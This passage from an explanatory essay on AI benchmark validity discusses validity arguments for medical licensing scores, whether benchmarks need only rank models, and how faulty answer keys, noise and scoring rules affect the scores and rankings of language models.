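| The model can answer other multiple-choice questions of this kind | Hardly at all | Coverage of the subjects; results with other question formats and settings |
| A model with a higher score will do better in a PhD qualifying examination | To another measurable outcome | Correlation with results in that examination |
| A model with a higher score will diagnose patients better | To an outcome that may depend on a different ability | Correlation with diagnostic accuracy or, failing that, evidence that scientific and medical reasoning are linked |
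| The model can reason scientifically | To a construct | Internal structure; convergent and discriminant validity; a theory of how the construct relates to others |

Even an inference that looks small may need checking. Salaudeen and colleagues consider it reasonable to infer from success at the International Mathematical Olympiad that a model can solve textbook problems in linear algebra. But Olympiad problems are meant to be solvable with school mathematics, so success on them may not show that a model knows linear algebra. They have a stronger case for rejecting the inference from Olympiad success to human-expert-level reasoning. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025) reduces their framework to three questions for policymakers: what exactly the claim is, what the developer tested, and whether the two match.

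### From licensing questions to advising patients

Suppose a company reports that its model answered 460 of 500 medical licensing questions correctly (92%), and claims that the model has medical knowledge and is safe to advise patients. The table breaks this argument into Kane's four steps, plus a fifth for the construct.

| Step | What has to be true | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring: the 460 answers marked right are right | The answer key is correct and the scoring software reads answers properly | Doctors' review of the key; a manual check of some scored answers |
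| Generalisation: the model would get about 92% on other licensing questions | The 500 questions are typical, and the model had not seen them | Standard error; repeated runs; new questions written after the model's training |
| Construct: the model has medical knowledge | Success comes from knowing medicine, and the questions cover enough of it | A map of the content; the same problems without answer options or with changed details; closer agreement with other medical tests than with unrelated ones |
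| Extrapolation: the model gives patients good advice | It can use its knowledge when people describe their symptoms badly or leave some out | Consultations with actors, then studies with real patients |
| Implications: the company may offer it to patients | Dangerous errors are rare enough, and patients do no worse than they would without it | The frequency and severity of errors; a comparison with the care patients would otherwise get; monitoring after release |

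The standard error for generalisation is only 1.2 percentage points. It is the easiest figure in the table to obtain, and it is irrelevant to the last three steps.

Medical authorities don't accept multiple-choice results alone as evidence that even a person is ready to practise. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Sun, Gibbons and colleagues, 2025) notes that British medical students must pass both a knowledge test and an assessment of clinical and professional skills. Human candidates have also spent years in medical school, much of it around patients, and have learned a good deal that the questions don't test. A model with the same score doesn't have that background. Researchers can, however, gather evidence for the extrapolation from test scores to practice. When Google developed AMIE, a medical conversation system, actors played patients, and both they and medical specialists rated how it communicated,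 using criteria drawn partly from the British skills assessment.

The average score is an especially poor guide to safety because it treats all errors alike. GPT-4 reached a passing score on Japan's medical licensing examinations, but Sun and colleagues note that language models sometimes chose options that doctors must never choose. If four of the 40 wrong answers in the example would kill a patient, a model that scored 90% with no such errors might be better to consult.

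Measuring the rate of rare errors also takes far more test cases than measuring an average score. If a model gave no dangerous advice in 500 independent cases, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6% (at 95% confidence), or about 600 cases in 100,000 consultations. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on what patients would do otherwise. Someone who can't see a doctor for a month may be better off with an imperfect adviser. Cizek would treat this question as separate from validity, but the company would still have to answer it.

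### How much has to be done again?

A test can be useful even if nobody agrees on what it measures. If scores on one set of problems reliably predict success on another, a company can use them to make that prediction, whether the underlying ability is reasoning, memory or something else. Salaudeen and colleagues accept this, and follow psychometricians who reject Messick's view that all validity is construct validity. But the prediction still needs evidence from AI models, and a correlation that the College Board found among students would not be enough.

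Wang and colleagues take a middle position. They share the doubts about human tests but want to use psychometric methods to discover constructs that suit AI. They cite an analysis of 29 language models on 27 tasks, which found that three factors accounted for 82% of the variation in scores. Its researchers called the factors reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. Wang and colleagues hope that such constructs will predict how a model does on tasks nobody has tried. They even suggest that high scores on the right constructs would let people confidently predict how a medical assistant will perform without testing it on specific tasks. An analysis of 29 models is weak evidence for that. The researchers also named the factors after seeing which tasks went together, so someone still has to show that the first factor measures reasoning.

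Some knowledge tests need no construct, because they sample the task the user cares about. A publisher that wants a model to answer customers' questions about its catalogue can draw 500 past questions at random and have staff check the model's answers. It doesn't matter that no human population has taken the test, or whether the model "understands" books. Salaudeen and colleagues say that construct validity is trivially satisfied in such cases, which leaves the questions of whether the sample covers the task and whether conditions will stay the same. But the results wouldn't justify advertising the model as good at customer service in general.

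The doubt about invariance can also be tested. An analyst could use the students' and the 38 models' answers to the Chinese medical questions that Zheng and colleagues used to check whether the questions that are hard for students are also hard for models. Estimates for single questions would be rough with so few models, but a general mismatch should be visible. If the mismatch were limited to some questions, the analyst could remove them, as the College Board does with items that show strong DIF.

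Researchers can also do things to a model that they can't do to a student, such as erasing its memory of the previous question, reversing the answer options or retraining it on chosen material. Sühr and colleagues consider this a great advantage for building new tests. They also point out that it is unclear what the population of language models is, which is a problem for any test of invariance. One public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, but many are variants of a few originals, and a sample that represents today's models may not represent next year's.

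Salaudeen and colleagues call it intractable to build a tailored evaluation for every claim, but claims can share much of their evidence. In the licensing example, anyone who cites the model's 92% could use the same checks on scoring and generalisation, whatever their purpose. A company that sold the model to medical students as a revision aid could reuse those checks and most of the evidence about medical knowledge. It would then have to show that students learn from the model, which is much easier than showing that patients are safe with it.

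## The case that benchmarks need only rank models

Kane's steps are for claims about what a model can do. A researcher who has built two versions of a model and wants to keep the better one only needs the benchmark to put them in the right order. If it makes both look ten points better than they are, the researcher will still choose the right one.

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany, sets out this view in his book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025). In the institute's essay of the same name about the book, he lists common complaints, including that benchmarks invite gaming and give a distorted picture of what models can do, and agrees with all of them. He calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", because researchers ignored the statistical rules for using them and the field advanced anyway.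 He explains this by arguing that model rankings carry over from one dataset to another even though scores don't, which makes rankings "the primary scientific export of machine learning benchmarks". Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), an interview from October, sums up his opinion of present benchmarks as "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable".

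### Progress without validation

Quanta's introduction to the interview gives two examples of useful comparisons. In 1987, a speech benchmark from DARPA, the American defence research agency, showed that the most advanced AI of the time did no better than simple statistical methods. In 2012, a neural network called AlexNet easily beat its rivals at classifying ImageNet photographs and set off the deep learning boom. Researchers could see from these results which approach to work on next, without having to define vision or speech understanding.

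If the field needs only such comparisons, much of what examination bodies do would not be worth the effort for a benchmark maker. Examination bodies have several people check each item, but *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from Hardt's department at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports that when annotators are unreliable, a benchmark maker does best to collect only one label per item. CIFAR-10 is a crude-looking set of tiny images in ten classes, such as frogs and trucks, but it ranks popular models much as ImageNet does, and more than 15,000 papers have used it.

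This history can't show that validation would have been a waste of effort. Hardt himself calls the success of benchmarks a hindsight observation, and nobody can find out how the field would have progressed in the 2010s with better-validated ones, though researchers can check whether the rankings were sound.

### Rebuilding the ImageNet test

For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues made a new ImageNet test set of 10,000 images. They collected photographs from the same website and period as the originals and gave crowd workers nearly the same instructions. Then they ran old and new models on both sets. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the order of the models hardly changed. The table shows six of the models and their ranks among all those tested.

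| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet-A | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.1% | 65.3% | 30 | 30 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

The test's 10,000 images are too few to separate the models that changed places at the top, since each new score has a margin of error of about 0.9 points. The experiment is therefore much better evidence for ranking clearly different models than for naming a winner.

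The scores depended on a detail of how the makers chose the images. Crowd workers had selected the candidate photographs that showed, say, a particular breed of dog. When Recht and colleagues kept only the photographs that workers had selected most often, models scored 2.1 points higher on average than on the original test. When they used photographs that workers had selected about as often as those in the original test, models scored 11.8 points lower. The labels were correct in both versions, and the difference of about 14 points was as large as the gap between the best and worst convolutional networks developed after AlexNet.

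Recht and colleagues suggest a simple model of how scores could fall so far without changing the order. Each AI model has a skill s and each image a difficulty τ, and the chance of a correct answer is Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If difficulties are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, accuracy is

Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1)).

With σ = 1 and μ = 0, models with skills of 1 and 1.5 score 76% and 86%. If the average difficulty, μ, rises to 0.5, their scores fall to 64% and 76%. The order stays the same, and the stronger model loses less, as in the real data.

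This is almost the Rasch model, with a slightly different curve, and it makes the same strong assumption that a single ability determines how models do on every item. If one model were better at animals and another at vehicles, a new test with more vehicles could reverse their order. The ranking view doesn't use psychometrics, but it relies on an assumption that psychometricians routinely check.

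The assumption held up well for image classifiers. In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built a dataset as large as ImageNet but otherwise as different as they could make it, with unrelated classes, images from across the web and no human labelling. They trained nine network designs on it from scratch, ranging from AlexNet to more recent ones. Accuracy was about 40% to 60%, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, but the nine designs ranked in exactly the same order. Researchers in the 2010s would probably have preferred the same designs if they had used ImageNot, a much messier benchmark.

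### Why a test set can last

Developers train a model on one part of a dataset and test it on a held-out part. In theory the held-out part becomes less reliable with reuse, because each published score reveals a little about the answers. Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 yes-or-no items with secret answers. Someone submits 1,000 sheets of random guesses, keeps the roughly 500 that score above 50%, and answers each item by majority vote among them. The combined sheet will score about 57%, but it would score 50% on new items.

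If developers choose k models without looking at earlier results, the largest error in the models' scores on n items grows roughly as √(log k/n). Going from 1,000 models to 100,000 then raises that error by about 29%. If each choice can depend on earlier scores, as in the guessing example, the error can grow as √(k/n), and the same increase in models can make it ten times as large.

In 2019, after researchers had reused the ImageNet test for years, Recht and colleagues compared models' scores on it with their scores on a new test. Each extra point on the original test went with about 1.1 points on the new one. If part of the later models' progress had come from fitting the original test's particular images, they would have gained less on the new test than on the old one. Recht and colleagues point out that reuse could still have inflated every model's score by the same amount, but that would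 not change the ranking.

One possible reason is that researchers mostly build on models that clearly beat the previous best, and ignore small differences among the rest. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, made this habit a rule for competitions. The leaderboard shows a new score only if it beats the team's earlier best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. Someone submitting random guesses would learn very little. They proved that under this rule the error in the best score grows only with a power of log k, however the team uses the feedback.

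Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, found another reason, which is that models tend to make the same mistakes. Among 66 ImageNet models, two models were on average both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent. A model that repeats its predecessor's mistakes is unlikely to get a lucky score. The researchers calculated that ImageNet's 50,000 test images could give scores within one percentage point of the truth for at least 257,397 models of typical accuracy, and for about four times as many after allowing for the models' similarity. This calculation assumes that developers choose the models in advance, which they don't, so it explains only part of why ImageNet has lasted so long.

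Shared mistakes also make the difference between two models' scores more precise than the scores themselves. If two models score 80% and 78% on 10,000 items and are both right or both wrong on 85% of them, the standard error of the difference is about 0.39 points, compared with 0.58 if their mistakes were independent.

### Unequal preparation

The ImageNet models all learned from the same training images. Language models learn from different and often secret collections of text, and some developers include far more material that resembles popular benchmarks. Even if this material contains none of the actual test items, which would be the separate problem of contamination, a weaker model may rank above a stronger one because it trained on more of it. Hardt compares this to choosing between a better student and a worse one who prepared more for the exam.

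Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, propose giving every model the same practice before it takes a benchmark, by training it further on that benchmark's own training questions, which are separate from the test items. They tried this with 61 models on 24 benchmarks, which meant training 1,464 versions of the models. The table gives the agreement between rankings, measured by Kendall's tau, from the paper's 2026 version.

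| Rankings compared | Models as released | After equal training |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of benchmarks, average | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Two mathematics benchmarks | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Two medical benchmarks | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Medicine and general question answering | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Language understanding and natural science | 0.33 | 0.71 |

Without ties, the rise from 0.52 to 0.76 means that two benchmarks put about 88% of pairs of models in the same order instead of 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. For models that had not been tuned to follow instructions, skill at predicting ordinary text before the extra training already matched the later rankings well (0.78), which is evidence that the training itself did not impose a common order.

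After equal training, the medical benchmarks agree with general question answering as closely as they agree with each other, so their rankings provide no discriminant evidence that they measure medical knowledge in particular. A single factor, which rises with the computation used to train the model, accounts for 86% of the variation in scores. This need not matter to someone choosing a model to adapt, who could save money by running fewer benchmarks.

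After the extra training, however, the ranking shows which model would do best once adapted, while a company buying a finished assistant wants to know how it performs as sold. In 2025 Zhang and colleagues recommended their method as a default part of benchmarking, but the 2026 version presents it as a complement to ordinary testing. The method is also hard to apply to the models people most want to compare. The 61 models were all small, with at most 14 billion parameters, and some companies don't readily let outsiders train their commercial models. Many newer benchmarks also have no training questions. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) addresses this last problem with a form of reinforcement learning that needs no separate training data, and which made the rankings on two mathematics benchmarks agree more closely.

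### Combining many tasks

A language model can attempt almost any task, so developers often average its results across many tasks. Suppose three models, K, L and M, take multiple-choice tests in mathematics and law, and the benchmark's makers later add a medical test.

| Model | Mathematics | Law | Medicine | Average of first two | Average of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 90 | 70 | 50 | 80.0 | 70.0 |
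| L | 78 | 78 | 74 | 78.0 | 76.7 |
| M | 70 | 74 | 90 | 72.0 | 78.0 |

K leads when the benchmark has two tasks and comes last when a third is added, although its scores on the first two haven't changed. The ranking also depends on how the makers combine the results. If they average each model's ranks on the three tasks instead of its scores, L wins.

Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, compare tasks to voters and models to candidates. Under this comparison, Arrow's impossibility theorem from voting theory applies to any benchmark that combines rankings of three or more models. No method of combining them can always rank one model above another when every task does, prevent a single task from deciding the whole ranking, and also keep the order of two models independent of the other models included. In one of their examples,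 two models tie on win rate over nine tasks. Adding a weak model breaks the tie, because one of the tied models beats it on all nine tasks and the other on only six.

Averaging scores avoids that problem but gives more weight to tasks on which scores are spread out. If the makers replaced half the medical answers with random ones, the models' expected scores on medicine would stay in the same order, but the gaps between them would halve. With four options per question, the expected averages would be 65.8 for K, 68.5 for L and 67.2 for M, so L would rank first.

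Zhang and Hardt searched for the mixture of such noise that would disturb each benchmark's ranking most. On OpenLLM, a leaderboard with six varied tasks, the worst mixture they found reversed the order of 54% of pairs of models. On GLUE, whose tasks are more alike, the worst mixture reversed 11%. Noise in practice is unlikely to be this damaging, but even when at least half the answers in every OpenLLM task stayed correct, 13% of pairs could change places. Benchmarks whose tasks ranked models more differently were generally less stable. A benchmark maker can get a more stable ranking by choosing similar tasks, but the average then covers less of what models do.

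### Decisions that need a score

*Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (2022) distinguishes whether a model is good enough from whether it is better than an alternative. Rankings help only with the second question. A buyer who required 75% accuracy from an image classifier would have accepted ResNet-152 based on the original ImageNet test, where it scored 78.3%, but rejected it based on the new one, where it scored 67.0%, even though it ranked 21st on both.

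Rankings are also not enough for safety decisions. If three medical assistants give dangerous advice in 8%, 4% and 1% of cases, a ranking correctly puts the 1% assistant first, but a hospital that can accept dangerous advice in only 0.1% of cases has to reject all three. A regulator that wants extra checks on dangerous models can't rely on rank either, because a rule covering the top three would cover three models every year, whether or not any of them was dangerous.

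Buyers sometimes need only a comparison, such as when they are choosing among models at the same price. If the better model costs twice as much, they also need to know how many fewer errors it would make, which they can't work out from its rank.

A defender of rankings could add current care to the list, so that the hospital compares each assistant with the care its patients get now. That comparison is sensible, but the evidence for stable rankings doesn't cover it. The evidence comes from image classifiers trained on the same data and language models given the same extra training, not from doctors. Salaudeen and Hardt also warn against extending their result to benchmarks used as valid scores of what a model can do.

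## Whether faulty questions and noise change the conclusions

A benchmark with faulty items gives wrong scores but may still rank models correctly, depending on how many items are faulty and whether the models respond to them differently. Scores would also vary somewhat by chance, even if every item were sound.

### How many items are faulty

Estimates of how many questions are faulty vary widely, partly because auditors check different items and count different things as faults. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, manually checked 5,700 MMLU questions and estimated that 6.49% of the benchmark contains errors, including unclear wording and wrong answer keys. In virology, 57% of the questions they analysed had an error.

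In a preprint dated 1 December 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder used AI models to look for more errors in MMLU's answer key. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), they gave 5,406 MMLU questions to 12 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all 12 models chose the same answer and the key listed a different one. Yue and Vance could settle 63 of these cases, and the key was wrong in all 63. One question asks what happens when Americans import a Chinese-made entertainment system. The keyed answer is that net exports and GDP both fall, while the models answered that GDP stays the same. Gema and colleagues had already caught 34 of the 63 errors, so 29 were new.

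Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has a larger problem, though auditors disagree about its size. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI for scientific research, checked the biology and chemistry answers against published literature and judged about 29% of them wrong or misleading. Phan and colleagues, who maintain the exam, put expert disagreement in biology, chemistry and health at about 18%, slightly above their 15.4% for the whole exam. Their figure rises to 25% if an item counts whenever a single expert dissents, so much of the dispute is about how many experts must dissent before an item counts.

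Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, put it higher still. The team, from the Chinese company Alibaba, had experts check all 2,500 items and compared the keys with repeated attempts by several models. They passed 668 items unchanged, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. The 73% that didn't pass unchanged can't all be counted as having wrong keys, because some repairs changed only the worked solution, which doesn't affect scores, and reviewers often couldn't decide on items in physics, engineering and the humanities.

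In programming benchmarks, automated tests serve as the answer key. SWE-bench gives a model a real bug report from an open-source project and runs tests on the code it writes. In 2024 OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and kept the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified, but some of these were still flawed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found 59.4% of the 138 flawed. Most of the flawed tasks had tests that required something the description never mentioned, such as a particular function name.

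OpenAI picked tasks that were hard for o3, so the 59.4% error rate applies only to those tasks, not to the whole benchmark. But the 82 flawed tasks still make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500 tasks. A model that failed all of them could score at most 83.6%, and the leading score had already reached 80.9%.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but later estimated that about 30% of its 731 public tasks are broken too, according to *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026). A cleaned version, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), keeps 642 of the 731 tasks, some after repairs. Tests can also be too lenient. *TestJack* (2026) reports an audit of solutions that had passed. The audit rejected 7.6% of them on SWE-bench Verified, lowering the measured success rate from 80.5% to 74.4%, and 29.2% on SWE-bench Pro, lowering the rate from 51.4% to 36.4%.

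Exams for people also contain errors in their answer keys. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of how models handle statistics exams, reports that the key was wrong for two of the 25 multiple-choice questions in a high-school exam and for none of the 48 in two other exams. The researchers checked only questions that at most one model had answered correctly, so they could have missed other errors.

### Finding faulty items from the pattern of answers

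Reading every item is slow, so Truong and colleagues use item statistics to decide which ones experts should read first. If a model's average score really summarises its ability, the answers follow a Rasch model, and models that get one item right should be more likely to get any other item right. The procedure has four steps:

1. Make a table of which models answered which items correctly.
2. Estimate the correlation between each pair of items.
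3. Average each item's correlations with all the others.
4. Give an expert the 50 items with the lowest averages.

The correlation in step 2 is the tetrachoric correlation, which treats each right or wrong answer as the visible result of a hidden continuous score. Suppose 80 models answer two items: 30 get both right, 25 only the first, 20 only the second, and 5 neither. The correlation is negative because it has the same sign as 30 × 5 − 25 × 20 = −350. A single negative pair may be due to chance, but an item that correlates negatively with most of the benchmark is worth checking.

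Truong and colleagues tested this on GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark, because other researchers had already labelled 88 of its 997 items invalid. They found those items faster with their statistics than with simpler measures of disagreement among models. They then applied the method to nine benchmarks, including medical questions, Thai school exams and a safety test, using answers from 40 to 91 models. In the best case, experts confirmed a fault in 42 of the 50 flagged items (84%). Some faults came from the scoring software, which marked "$7.00" wrong on one GSM8K item because the answer key had "$7". In a Thai item, text-recognition software had apparently turned a seven into a three, which left no correct option.

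The 84% should be compared with the share of invalid questions an expert would find by reading at random. On GSM8K, about 30 of the first 100 questions were invalid, counting grading faults, so a random 50 would include about 15 invalid ones. The method still saves work, but less than a comparison with the original 88 labels would suggest.

It also misses some faults. An item that every model fails has no correlation with anything, and a fault that affects strong and weak models alike doesn't produce a negative correlation. It is worth having experts separately read the items that every model fails. In VQA v2, a benchmark of questions about images, *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) counts an answer as disputed if at most three of ten human annotators gave it. 13% of all questions have a disputed answer, compared with 53% of those that every model fails. But benchmarks built from questions that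 fool models aren't necessarily worse, since AdVQA was built that way and has a smaller share of disputed questions than VQA v2.

A sound item can also look faulty if the benchmark draws on several abilities. Truong and colleagues show that the covariance of items j and k then has roughly the sign of

λ_jᵀ Σ λ_k,

where λ holds an item's weight on each ability and Σ holds the variances and covariances of the abilities among models. Take one item that needs only mathematics and another that needs only law. If both abilities have a standard deviation of 1, the expression is simply the correlation between them. If models trained heavily on mathematics tended to be weak in law, that correlation might be −0.3, and a good mathematics item in a benchmark made up mostly of law questions would end up on the expert's list. Models that are better at one thing are usually better at others too, so such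 false alarms should be uncommon on knowledge tests.

Yue and Vance look for questions on which all models disagree with the key, but this method misses faulty keys when the models are divided. Their questions included 85 whose keys Gema and colleagues had already corrected. The 12 models unanimously disagreed with the original key on only 34 of these, so relying on unanimity would have missed the other 60%.

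Unanimity is also weaker evidence on harder questions. In *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), when eight AI-generated answers to a medical question all agreed, the shared answer was wrong 13.4% of the time on MedQA and 79.0% of the time on the much harder MedXpertQA. Models make similar mistakes. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026), two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with 26% to 27% expected by chance. Yue and Vance's models were probably right so often because most of MMLU is now easy for them.

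### When errors change a ranking

Suppose 50 of a benchmark's 1,000 items have a wrong answer key. A model's answers might match any number of those wrong keys, from none to all 50. The table shows how many of the 950 sound items two models could have answered correctly, given their recorded scores.

| Recorded scores | Sound items right, lower-scoring model | Sound items right, higher-scoring model |
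|---|---|---|
| 60% and 75% | 550–600 | 700–750 |
| 94% and 96% | 890–940 | 910–950 |

If 50 of a benchmark's 1,000 items have wrong answer keys, a model that scores 60% answered between 550 and 600 of the sound items correctly, and one that scores 75% answered between 700 and 750. These ranges don't overlap, so the order is right however the models answered the faulty items. Scores of 94% and 96% could be in the wrong order, because the lower-scoring model may have answered 940 sound items correctly and the other 910. A model that knew every answer would score 95%, so the one at 96% must have matched at least ten wrong keys. In general, faulty items can't reverse the order of two models if the gap between their scores is larger than the share of faulty items.

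Faulty items can reverse a smaller lead only if the models answer them differently, and often they don't. Yue and Vance's 12 models all gave the same correct answer to 61 of the 63 questions with a wrong key, so every model lost a mark on each of those 61. This lowered every score by about 1.1 percentage points and changed no ranks.

An audit of medical questions in *From Small to Large* (2026) shows the same thing. The auditor, Claude Opus 5.5, judged the answer keys of 612 questions without seeing how other models had answered, and 125 questions remained flagged as faulty. Removing them raised all 12 models' scores by two to three points and changed the order only by separating two models that had been tied. The flagged questions included 60 of the 445 that divided the four leading models and 65 of the other 167. Most of those 167 had been missed by all 12 models, and questions that every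 model misses can't affect the order. Doctors haven't yet confirmed the flags, so the exact counts are provisional.

HLE has far more errors, but correcting them didn't change the order either. The table gives accuracy on the text-only questions before and after Zhai and colleagues' corrections.

| Model | Original HLE | Corrected HLE |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% |
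| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% |

The gaps between models did change. Qwen3-Max's lead over DeepSeek-V3.2 fell from 5.1 points to 1.8 after the corrections. If the corrections are right, the original scores were also 8 to 12 points too low as a measure of AI knowledge. Some of the increase in scores may be circular, because the reviewers consulted models' answers while correcting the answer keys.

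GSM8K is the clearest case in which errors changed the conclusion. In a comparison by Truong and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom on the original benchmark and second from the top on a version that other researchers had corrected. Leading models answer nearly all of GSM8K correctly, so a few dozen faulty items can easily outweigh the real differences between them. Stricter tests also changed the rankings on SWE-bench Verified. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* reports that, among the 30 highest-ranked entries, these tests rejected about 20% of the solutions that had passed, and all 30 entries changed rank.

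Hardt's claim that rankings survive bad data therefore holds up well for models whose scores are far apart. It is much less reliable at the top of a nearly saturated benchmark, where companies compete over a point or two.

### Chance in the items and in the answers

Chance also matters most for close scores. If the models at 94% and 96% had each answered 1,000 sound, independent items, the 2-point difference between them would have a margin of error of about 1.9 points. For the models at 60% and 75%, the 15-point difference would have a margin of error of about 4 points.

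Related items make these margins wider. If items come in groups of m and the results within a group correlate at r, the standard error grows by a factor of

√(1 + (m − 1)r).

With 1,000 items in groups of ten and r = 0.2, the factor is 1.67, so a model that scores 80% has a standard error of 2.1 points instead of 1.3.

Running a model several times removes only part of the noise. With n items and K runs of each, the standard error of the average is

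√((B + W/K)/n),

where B is the variance between items in the model's chance of success and W is the average variance between runs on the same item. Suppose a model always solves 60% of the items in some large pool and has an even chance on the rest. Its true score is 80%, B is 0.06 and W is 0.10. On 200 items drawn from the pool, the standard error is 2.8 points after one run and 1.9 after ten. More runs can never bring it below 1.7, because the remaining error comes from the choice of items.

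Variation between runs matters in its own right to some users, such as a company that automates a task and needs the model to get it right every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind benchmark, tested this consistency with 544 easy prompts, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in 136 families of four closely related tasks, and each of 18 models answered every prompt six times.

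If a model gets c of its six answers to a prompt right, the chance that four answers drawn from the six are all correct is

C(c, 4)/C(6, 4),

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four from c. Kelly and colleagues multiply this chance across the four prompts of a family, so the result is the chance of 16 correct answers out of 16. The measure is harsh. A single mistake in a family's 24 answers cuts its score from 100% to 33%.

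| Model | Average accuracy | All 16 answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The stricter measure barely changes the ranking. Among the 18 models, only two pairs of adjacent models swap places, and the differences within those pairs are well within the margins of error. The measure is much more useful for deciding whether to leave a model unsupervised than for deciding which model is better. On average, about half of the shortfall from 100% came from prompts that a model failed in all six runs, and half from prompts that it sometimes got right.

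Models probably fail less often on easy tasks in general than on these prompts, because Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one model had got wrong during development. Four people tried the original prompt in each family, and individually they were right 90.8% of the time, even though the researchers had dropped prompts that fewer than three of the four could solve. Nobody asked them to answer repeatedly, so there is no human figure to compare with the 92.4%.

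Results can also depend heavily on which version of a task a benchmark includes. In one spatial reasoning family with four versions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, which accounted for 78 of the family's 89 wrong answers. A benchmark with only one of the other three versions would have made almost every model look competent at that task. The versions differ in names, layout and sometimes the correct answer, so comparing them doesn't isolate sensitivity to wording.

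Variation over longer periods is harder to interpret. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and found a few clear inconsistencies. Companies may have updated their chatbots in that time, so some of the changes may not be due to chance.

### Differences between scorers

The rule for scoring an answer can matter more than faulty questions or noise. In *Same Outputs, Different Scores* (2026), researchers kept models' answers fixed and changed only how they scored the answers that the software couldn't read. Accuracy moved by up to 22 percentage points on one benchmark and by 1 to 9 points on several others. On a test with two options, random guesses are right half the time, so if the software can't read 44% of the answers, replacing them with guesses instead of marking them wrong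 adds 22 points. A model that phrases its answers unusually can drop many places in a ranking because of the scoring rule, and running it again won't reveal the problem.

Many benchmark makers use another AI model to judge free-form answers. On simple decisions, these judges do about as well as people. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), agreement on whether an answer was correct had a kappa of 0.79 to 0.81 between AI judges and human scorers, and 0.80 between two humans. Agreement on what kind of mistake a wrong answer contained was much lower, both between AI judges and humans and between the two humans.

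Agreement figures don't show whether a judge is too lenient or too strict. *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026) compares three AI graders on about 1,000 short answers. GPT wrongly passed 77 answers and wrongly failed 77, so its pass rate was right. Qianwen made slightly more mistakes, but it wrongly passed 44 and wrongly failed 125, so its pass rate was about 8 points too low. All three graders were wrong together on 89 answers, and combining them produced 156 mistakes, two more than GPT made alone.

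Kelly and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to judge the answers and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to re-examine those marked wrong. Claude flagged only 3% of these as possibly correct. The check did not cover answers marked right, so it can't show how often Gemini marked wrong answers right.

### Reliability compared with human tests

Total scores from two sittings of the paper SAT correlated at 0.93. A rough equivalent for Humanity's First Exam is one minus the ratio of error variance to the variance of the models' scores. The average accuracies of the 18 models have a standard deviation of about 8.1 points and a typical standard error of about 1.3, which gives a reliability of about 0.97. This estimate accounts for the choice of prompts and differences between runs, but not for the judge's mistakes.

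The figure is high mainly because the models' accuracies range from 69% to 98%. The five most accurate models are within 1.7 points of one another, and each of their scores has a margin of error of at least 1.5 points.

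## Whether benchmarks measure the abilities they are named after

A benchmark can rank models reliably and still measure something other than the ability in its name. To find out what it measures, researchers have to compare it with tests of other abilities or study how models arrive at their answers.

### Separating the ability from the method

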